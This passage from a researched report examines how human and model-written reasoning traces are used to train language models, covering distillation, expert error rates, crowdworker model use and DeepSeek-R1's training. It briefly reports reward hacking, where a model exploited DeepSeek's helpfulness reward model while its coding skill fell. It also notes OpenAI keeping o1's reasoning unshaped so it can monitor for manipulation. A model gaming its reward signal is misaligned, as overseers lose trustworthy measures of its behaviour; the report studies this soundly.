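The first two rows have the same questions and answers, so only the reasoning differs. The generated reasoning did better by 3.7 and 7.1 points. Wang suspects that the student learned more easily from a familiar style. But the traces from Qwen3.8-Max were in the real style of that family and gave much lower scores. The answers also differed there, so familiarity may still help, but it isn't enough on its own.

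The gain on HumanEval+ is also uncertain, because Wang trained each version only once and the scores fluctuated. The student trained on Fable 5's own reasoning scored 66.5% after 600 updates, ten points more than the student it was compared with. Its score then fell to 33.5% after 1,200 updates and was 64.6% at the end. The lead on MBPP+ held at all five checkpoints. The paper also advertises a service that supplies such traces, so an independent replication would be useful.

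A judge model rated how likely each trace was to be genuine. Real traces averaged 0.66 and generated ones 0.68. When the critic chose the best of four generated traces, the chosen traces averaged 0.82. The ratings measure style and don't show whether the reasoning was correct.

### How much of the expert's thinking survives

These methods pass on very different amounts of an expert's work:

| Method | What the model sees | What it has to supply |
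|---|---|---|
| STaR's rationalization | Final answer | All the steps |
| *Weasel* | One action at a time | The reason for each action |
| *TraceForge* | Complete answer from another model | The reasoning before it |
| DAIL | Expert's whole solution | Skipped steps and new wording |

Only DAIL is designed to preserve the expert's explanation, and Mendes and colleagues didn't measure how much of it remained after rewriting. The best indirect evidence is that a model trained towards a copy of itself that had read the full solution scored 44.0% on BeyondAIME, compared with 38.1% when the copy had seen only the answer and intermediate results. The expert's explanation therefore seems to have helped beyond supplying those results, although this is a single test of 100 problems.

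A direct measure would be to list the ideas in each solution and count how many appear in the rewritten version. Wu and colleagues did something similar in medicine, counting how many of the clinicians' reasons appeared in a model's output. The short solution to the divisibility problem has two main ideas, adding the groups and subtracting the overlap twice. A rewrite that reached 40 by listing all the numbers would be correct but contain neither idea.

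The training examples for the Qwen3 models probably left out much of each proof. Complete traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the researchers cut each one off after 256, which they judged long enough to cover the expert's method. The 669 examples contained only about 170,000 tokens in total. An opening of that length can describe the plan of an olympiad proof but will often end before the difficult steps, so the gains may come mostly from a change in how the models begin.

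Losing part of a trace isn't always harmful. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of model-written traces, about 20% of all tokens, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rest. Its average score on three tests rose from 73.5% to 75.2%. Most of the increase came from a 30-problem exam, where the gain was little more than one problem. The middle of a model's trace often contains repeated checks and detours that a student model can do without. Experts have usually removed the detours from their proofs already, so a missing step is more likely to matter.

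Rewriting also can't restore what the expert never wrote down, such as the ideas that failed. A teacher given the solution can explain it without inventing them. In the divisibility example, it doesn't need to try 46 or test the method on numbers below 16, although these habits would help a student with a new problem.

Research on a related method suggests that this can damage a model's reasoning. In on-policy self-distillation, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student writes its own attempt, and a copy of the student that has seen the solution provides a target for every token. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that the method made five reasoning models worse at long reasoning. The training penalised self-correction and made the reasoning branch at fewer points.

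*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues) links similar losses in mathematics to the teacher's confidence. A teacher with a lot of information expresses less uncertainty, and the student learns to do the same without having the information. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) adds that such a teacher may favour steps that the student cannot infer from the problem.

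DAIL trains on rewritten solutions rather than the student's own attempts, and its negative reference discourages some unjustified jumps. But its teacher has the same advantage over the student, and its tabulated results for reasoning models stop at 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Shorter, more confident reasoning helps under such a limit but could hurt on problems that need a long search.

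## How complete and correct expert-written reasoning is

A model that rewrites an expert's solution can't restore what the expert left out, and it may repeat the expert's mistakes. How much this matters depends on how well experts can report their thinking and how often their written reasoning is correct. Psychologists have studied such reports for decades. The evidence on correctness comes mainly from published exams, because companies keep most of the reasoning they buy private.

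### Reasons that people give afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own judgements. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it had any effect.

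Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When asked to explain a judgement, people name a plausible cause. This guess can be right, especially when the real cause is obvious. But in several experiments, outsiders who only heard the situation described guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. If experts behave like this too, a model might be able to make up much the same justifications from just the question and the answer.

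Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that participants had some access to them. Choosing stockings also differs from solving an equation, where the solver has to keep intermediate results in mind and can report them.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, contrast thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thoughts. People who think aloud put into words whatever is already in mind during the task, which shouldn't change their thinking. Explaining requires information that the task doesn't, such as a reason for each move, and finding it changes what they attend to. People who have to justify a choice may start looking for the option they can best justify, even if another is better.

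In the divisibility problem from the first section, a solver thinking aloud might say "fifty-two, but the fifteens are in twice, so forty-six, no, they shouldn't be in at all, forty". If asked to explain the answer, the same solver might say "I used inclusion–exclusion because the groups overlap". The explanation is easier to read, but it leaves out the mistaken answer of 46 and how the solver noticed the mistake.

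Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero), although it tended to make people slower. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who worked silently, so the request changed how they worked.

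Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. In an experiment with four tasks, it changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles. Other researchers have found that it can hinder people on insight problems, where the solution seems to come all at once. Some steps in hard mathematics may be like this.

Reports from memory are less reliable than reports made during a task. In the four-task experiment, people reporting from memory forgot or invented a lot on every task. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who reported while making a decision produced more separate statements than people who reported afterwards, and revealed more about the steps before the choice.

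Developers don't necessarily need a faithful record of how an expert thought. If explaining makes people perform better, experts who explain as they work may produce better solutions, and a model could learn from those even if the experts would normally have worked differently. A faithful record matters more when the aim is to teach a model how to search for a solution, including how to notice and abandon a bad idea.

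### Steps that experts leave out

Thinking aloud captures only what a person is paying attention to, and practice makes many steps automatic. Cognitive task analysis is a way of interviewing experts to recover such steps. The interviewer goes through the task with the expert and asks about each action and decision.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much surgeons omit when they teach an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it, and compiled a full list of 46 steps with the help of interviews with three other surgeons. They then counted what the teachers had left out:

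| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The teachers explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. When the researchers later interviewed them to find the missing steps, they described 44% of all the steps without prompting and 66% after questions, so a third were still missing. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) had similarly found, in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, that surgeons who described a procedure from memory left out almost 70% of what a novice would need.

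These studies involved few surgeons, and surgery is a physical skill. Surgeons can show a movement without describing it. The full list may also include steps that a particular surgeon doesn't use. Mathematicians and lawyers do more of their work in words, so they may omit less. But surgeons left out decisions at least as often as anything else, and a reasoning trace should add decisions to a tidy solution.

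Asking several experts helps if they forget different things. If each of three experts independently has a 66% chance of mentioning a given step, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them mentions it. Without prompting, each expert's chance falls to 44% and the combined chance to 82%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a step that is automatic for one experienced surgeon is likely to be automatic for the others.

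Together, these results suggest a procedure for collecting traces:

1. Record experts while they work on a problem they haven't solved before, including their notes and abandoned attempts.
2. Ask them to say what they are thinking, and remind them to keep talking if they fall silent. Don't ask them to justify anything yet.
3. Afterwards, go through the recording with them. At each turning point, ask what they noticed, what else they considered and what would have changed their minds.
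4. Mark these later answers as reconstructions and keep them apart from the original record.

The questions in step 3 can't disturb the work because it is already finished, and the expert can answer them from the recording, which is more reliable than memory. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, solvers tended to reconstruct their reasoning, but the experiment didn't test records of this kind.

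### Errors in exams written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected from specialists to test leading models. Each question has a reference answer, and many have a rationale, a written solution explaining the answer. These rationales are a large public sample of expert-written reasoning.

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images, using independent experts and a program that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the verdict on the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's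 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29%, which would be about 93 questions. FutureHouse then published a smaller, vetted set.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who organised the exam, give lower estimates in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They acknowledge that reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes. They have also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they keep updating.

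Part of the difference comes from how auditors count errors. The organisers' estimate would have been 25% if they had relied on one reviewer per question. Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 90% of those but also 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer then rejects 18% of all answers, and half of the rejected answers are correct.

The exam's selection method also raised its error rate. The organisers accepted questions only if leading models failed them, and a model nearly always "fails" a question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%. These audits therefore don't measure how often experts are wrong in general, but they are more relevant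 to projects that pay experts for problems that current models can't solve, because those projects apply the same filter.

### Errors in the rationales

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some of the 1,143 needed changes only to the wording or the rationale, not to the answer.

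For the 1,832 questions that they didn't accept unchanged, the rationales were the weakest part:

| Subject | Question valid | Answer valid | Rationale invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | over 92% | 60% | 66% |
| Biology and medicine | over 92% | 59% | 66% |
| Chemistry | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Physics | 30% | under 30% | 11% |

Physics appears to have few invalid rationales only because the reviewers couldn't decide whether 67% of them were valid. The percentages also exclude the 668 accepted questions. If mathematics had the same share of accepted questions as the whole exam, and the rationales for those questions were all valid, about 48% of the mathematics rationales would be invalid.

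Not all of the defective rationales contain false reasoning. Zhai and colleagues also counted unnecessary steps and faulty notation as defects, and notation accounted for 63% of the rationale defects in computer science. In mathematics, the largest category made up 40%. They describe this category in one place as missing intermediate steps, but in their numbered list of defects as steps that contradict known facts, so it is hard to tell how many rationales were incomplete and how many were wrong.

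Some corrections are also debatable. One question is about how often a token is accepted in speculative decoding, where a fast draft model proposes tokens and a second model accepts or rejects them, if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, because the second model accepts a token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give it, and here p equals q. The original answer describes what happens on real chips, while the correction describes the algorithm in theory, so the fault may lie in the question for not specifying which case it covered.

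After the corrections, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2's score, for example, rose from 14% to 52%. These gains are weaker support than they seem, because the experts relied partly on the models' own attempts to make the corrections. Changing a reference answer to be closer to the models' answers would raise their scores whether or not the new answer was right.

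A smaller check on physics didn't depend on that process. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used 99 multi-step physical reasoning questions from the exam and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Given the sample size, the true error rate for such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 25%. The researchers later dropped 11 questions, some of which were inconsistent or too vague to have a single answer.

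Careful validation reduces such errors but doesn't remove disagreement. When other experts in the same field answered the questions in GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond comes, they got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Some of the remaining disagreements may be the validators' errors, since someone with a doctorate in chemistry isn't an expert on every reaction.

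### What errors do in training

A wrong reference answer has different effects from a wrong rationale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a wrong reference answer often wastes the problem, because none of the model's attempts matches that answer. It does more damage when the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the expert, because training then rewards the mistake and penalises the correct attempts.

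A wrong rationale does more harm in methods that train on the expert's reasoning. In DAIL, for example, if an expert's solution contains a false result, the teacher has to generate a justification for it, and the error may be harder to spot in the rewritten solution than in the original.

Developers can reduce this risk by having a model attempt each problem without seeing the solution and sending disagreements to a second expert. Disagreement is a particularly useful warning when the model is confident, because Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer. But this check catches only errors that change the final answer. Somebody has to read the argument to find faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, and the exam's reviewers often didn't have time to do that.

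### Text that people got from a model

Some of the reasoning that companies buy from people may come from a model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often workers used a model on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In June 2023, they paid workers a dollar each to summarise abstracts of medical papers, and collected 46 summaries. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and summaries by ChatGPT.

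The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 (33%) as synthetic with at least 98% probability. With so few summaries, the true share could have been as low as 20% or as high as 61%. Records of the workers' typing supported the labels. The classifier marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. Most of the text it marked as synthetic overlapped little with the abstract, so the workers had probably pasted it from somewhere else.

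The researchers repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about a third of 168 workers used a model. In a second test with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% without restrictions. It fell to 16% when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. Workers' own reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whose speed or pasted text showed that they had used a model admitted it.

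These figures are out of date, since both models and habits have changed. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They judged that 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk had used a model for at least one written answer. They detected no use in another Prolific group that they had asked not to use AI. They couldn't confirm who had used a model, and they counted help with grammar as use. Writing an opinion is also a different task from summarising a paper, so the lower figure for Prolific isn't evidence that use there has declined. The gap between the two websites is too large for these uncertainties to explain, which suggests that recruitment matters a great deal.

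Experts who write training data have a similar motive to use a model, since it can do in seconds what might take them an hour. The evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Some people doing paid AI training work have described using ChatGPT for it and telling it to avoid typical signs of machine writing. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, a platform for such work. One seller offered an account for $70, with a service to disguise the buyer's location, and claimed the account paid $35 an hour. A buyer could work under the name of someone who had passed the platform's checks, so a company can't assume the person it vetted wrote the text.

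### How reliable detection is

General-purpose detectors did badly in the 2023 research. GPTZero detected only 6 of 10 summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had made with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time in tests, but they had trained it on examples of the same task and the same model's output. A company that collects traces on many subjects would need new examples for each subject, and for each new model its experts might use.

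Some people are much better at recognising model-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers recruited five editors and writers who often worked with such text. Their majority vote misclassified only 1 of 300 articles. In a pilot test, only the annotator who edited model-written text every day had done well. However, a page of algebra offers far fewer stylistic clues than an article.

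Even a good detector will wrongly flag many honest people if few cheat. Suppose models wrote 100 of 1,000 traces, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 80 model-written traces and 45 human ones, so more than a third of the traces it flags are human-written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a 2026 survey of researchers who collect data from people, found that only five respondents (11%) had used automated detection, while 60% of those with more than five years' experience had noticed participants using models.

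Xu and Malkin found that records of copying and pasting were a relatively reliable sign. Preventing people from pasting removes this sign, and on Mechanical Turk it also lowered the quality of the data. The recordings suggested above for capturing experts' reasoning would also help, because someone retyping a solution from another screen writes it in order with few corrections, whereas someone working on a hard problem usually stops, crosses things out and goes back.

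Checking quality is a poor substitute for such records. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier labelled as synthetic were more alike than human ones, and they kept more of the essential keywords from the abstracts (40%, compared with 31%). A buyer who selected the summaries with the most keywords would therefore have favoured model-written ones. The same could happen with reasoning traces, since small models have often learned more from model-written text than from human text. A company might then conclude that its experts' traces work well when a model wrote them and the company has paid expert rates for distillation.

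## What AI developers report about their own training data

Most experiments on human-written reasoning have used small models and public datasets. For widely used models, the main public evidence comes from developers' technical reports. These reports are selective because companies have commercial reasons to keep their data private. They also rarely isolate the effect of one kind of data, since a new model usually differs from the last in size, pretraining and several stages of post-training.

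### From handwritten answers to model-written ones

OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes fine-tuning on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, then training a reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the rankings contained between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

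Meta stopped collecting handwritten answers for Llama 2 after 27,540 examples. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that they checked 180 examples by hand and found the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. They then moved the annotators to preference labelling and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that most answers used for fine-tuning came from the model, though annotators compared answers and could edit the better one. The model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best. The training data included more than 2.7 million model-written programming examples. When the researchers trained the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers, it didn't improve and sometimes became worse. They solved this by running the code and having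 the model fix what failed.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports the smallest share of human-annotated data. People annotated about 20,000 examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for preferences, and models generated more than 98% of the post-training data. The roughly 10,000 human examples for fine-tuning are close in number to InstructGPT's 13,000, and the main change was the volume of model-written text added to them.

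### DeepSeek's case against human traces

All of these models learned partly from answers that people had written. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train reasoning without any such examples. It released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account that September. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give three main reasons for avoiding human-written traces:

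- People can't write enough of them, and what they write contains human cognitive biases.
- A model that copies people can't become better than its examples, or discover ways of reasoning that people don't use.
- Human answers often omit reflection and checking, which a model needs to learn.

The second reason applies mainly to a model that only copies. If reinforcement learning follows, the model starts from the human traces but can move away from them. The traces could still do harm by making some approaches so unlikely that the model never tries them.

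### Group-relative rewards

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, applying reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The prompt required the model to reason before answering but did not specify how. A program then gave equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for following the required format, which placed the reasoning and the answer in separate marked blocks.

R1-Zero learned by GRPO, the method mentioned earlier that compares attempts at the same problem. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, …, the "advantage" of attempt i is

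Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose that four attempts at the divisibility problem from the first section end in 40, 46, 52 and 46, all in the right format. Ignoring the format reward, which is the same for each, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The values depend on how many attempts succeed:

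| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for more than a common one. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question, so if only one was correct, that attempt had an advantage of 3.87.

Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For each attempt, it maximises

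min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

where ρ is the attempt's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. Once a good attempt has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it still more likely earns nothing further. The researchers set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which allows an elevenfold increase. The last term, with β = 0.001, discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, which the researchers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

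An older method, proximal policy optimization, uses a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is difficult when the model may later reject what it has written. GRPO doesn't need this prediction, but it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, objects in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that dead ends in a successful attempt earn as much credit as the useful steps. The faulty attempt from the first section that reached 40 by counting zero would also have an advantage of 1.73.

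Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried process reward models, which judge each step of a model's reasoning. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct. Human labelling didn't scale, labels made by models might be unsatisfactory, and the model being trained would learn to exploit the reward model. They agreed that process reward models are good at picking the best of several answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues tested theirs, but considered the benefit during large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

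### What R1-Zero learned

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The model's reasoning also became longer and more self-critical. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. However, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some of the late change may therefore come from the higher limit.

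People still supplied much of what the program needed to check answers. The reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by software. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

Some of the tests used to check R1's answers came from both human and model work. For 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites, the original tests weren't public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The researchers discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and selected tests that caught known incorrect solutions. Contestants' old submissions thus helped to train R1 without anyone writing down how the contestants had solved the problems.

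### What people added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 separately, starting again from the same base model with thousands of "cold-start" examples of reasoning. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues describe how they made them:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each problem, and filters kept those that were readable and reached the right answer.
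2. Annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style.
3. A model used the annotators' versions as examples and rewrote more traces in the same style.
4. Annotators checked the results.

People therefore edited and checked this reasoning but didn't compose it. The process is roughly the reverse of DAIL, in which a model rewrites an expert's solution. The supplement doesn't give the number of traces rewritten or the annotators' qualifications.

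The reason for the editing was mainly commercial. Users find reasoning more engaging when it resembles a person's thoughts, so R1 often uses "I" where R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. The researchers warn that this style reflects their design choices and may make users trust the model more than they should.

After the cold start came reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, then a second round of reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA-Diamond is the set of graduate-level science questions used to test DAIL, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions:

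| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| R1 after 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek attributes the lower reasoning scores after the cold start to the small number of examples. But those few thousand traces raised the base model's AIME score from about 16% to 59%, roughly 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made through millions of attempts. The final R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored lower on CNMO and GPQA-Diamond. Several training stages separate the two models, so the table can't show whether the restyled traces caused the lower scores.

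About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning traces that R1 wrote after its first round of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek reused some of these from its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. For some tasks, a model also wrote the thinking that precedes the answer, and annotators checked the output for accuracy.

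### Model judges and readable reasoning

DeepSeek also used a model instead of people to judge helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 compared two answers to the same prompt four times, with the order chosen at random, and the researchers averaged the verdicts. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and made sure the preferred answers weren't longer overall. This produced 66,000 preference pairs for a reward model. A second reward model, for safety, was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts. The answers were labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines, but the paper doesn't specify who labelled them.

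The helpfulness model could be exploited. In one run, the scores it gave kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

That stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a helpfulness test judged by a model, from 75.6% to 92.3%. Some of this gain may reflect preparation for the test, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. Human votes are better evidence, and a week after its release R1 shared first place in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models.

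To stop R1 from mixing languages, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. A trace with 950 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.95 on an English question. They tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, which then kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in programming. They didn't report the same test on R1 itself.

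### The missing comparison

In their introduction, Guo and colleagues call the idea that human reasoning patterns limit exploration a hypothesis. In the supplement, they write that the study demonstrates that supervised fine-tuning may have this effect. However, they report no experiment that isolates the effect, and they never compared R1-Zero with a matched model trained on human traces.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to generate V3's reasoning data. V3 has the same base model as R1-Zero but more conventional post-training, and it scored 39.2% on AIME, about half of R1-Zero's score. Because V3's reasoning data came from a model, this comparison doesn't show how R1-Zero performs against a model trained on human reasoning traces.

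According to the supplement, small models trained on a good teacher's output consistently beat those trained on human data. Its results table compares R1's students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data are private and certainly not all human-written. A fair test would train two copies of one base model on the same problems, one with human traces and the other with restyled model traces, and then put both through the same reinforcement learning. The comparison by Du and colleagues comes closest, but it stopped before reinforcement learning.

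Another of DeepSeek's experiments suggests that copying isn't harmful in itself. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after it was instead trained to copy the 800,000 examples made for R1. For a model of this size, learning from a good teacher model's reasoning worked better than exploring on its own.

### Human text in pretraining

R1-Zero also learned from a great deal of human reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics and code in this text exposed the model to many reasoning traces, and that this enabled it to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

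Kambhampati also points out that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. R1-Zero initially averaged 15.6% on AIME. A model with that chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once in 16 attempts 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's early experiments with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models failed to improve AIME scores, and the researchers recommend starting with larger models. But they later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version with conventional post-training. A model's prior knowledge of the subject may therefore matter as well as its size.

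DeepSeek's researchers chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model, so its pretraining data couldn't have included reasoning traces from one. They didn't deliberately add model-written text to the training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but some of the web pages in it contained answers from OpenAI's models.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that the model hadn't copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The company hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check this directly. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, thought replications by other laboratories were good evidence that the method works without such copying.

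The widely quoted $294,000 training cost of DeepSeek-R1 covers chip rental for training R1-Zero and R1 and for creating their fine-tuning data. It doesn't include the base model, which cost about $6 million, or the annotators' pay.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, four months before R1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought, through which it learned to correct mistakes and try other approaches. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

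OpenAI's announcement of o1 describes the training as "highly data-efficient" but doesn't specify what data it used. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, points out that this could refer to the number of tokens or examples, and might or might not include model-generated text. It also lists four training methods that fit OpenAI's description. The announcement doesn't rule out that OpenAI started with human-written traces.

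In an OpenAI forum talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo, one of o1's developers, gave a reason for using reinforcement learning. He said examples of extended thinking are hard to find because people rarely write down their inner monologue, so the researchers wanted the model to develop its own way of reasoning. His argument is about scarcity, whereas DeepSeek's is partly about quality. Recordings of experts at work could reduce the scarcity, but they wouldn't answer the objection that copying people limits a model.

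DeepSeek edited and rewarded its model's reasoning to make it pleasant to read, while OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. OpenAI did this partly because it hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. Such monitoring requires the model to express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI concluded that it couldn't train the reasoning to comply with its policies or please users.

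### Safety reasoning without human-written traces

Safety is a harder case for reinforcement learning than mathematics because a program can't compare a refusal with an answer key. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes how the company taught its o-series models to reason about safety without human-written traces or answers. People wrote the safety policies, and models did most of the rest:

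1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
2. This model answers prompts with the relevant policy in view, and refers to the policy in its reasoning.
3. The researchers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers.
4. During reinforcement learning, a reward model that can see the policy scores new answers.

Suppose someone asks for a historical essay on poisons, with detailed methods of preparation. A model given the policy might reason that the history is allowed but the methods aren't, and write the essay without them. After training, it should make the same distinction without being given the policy.

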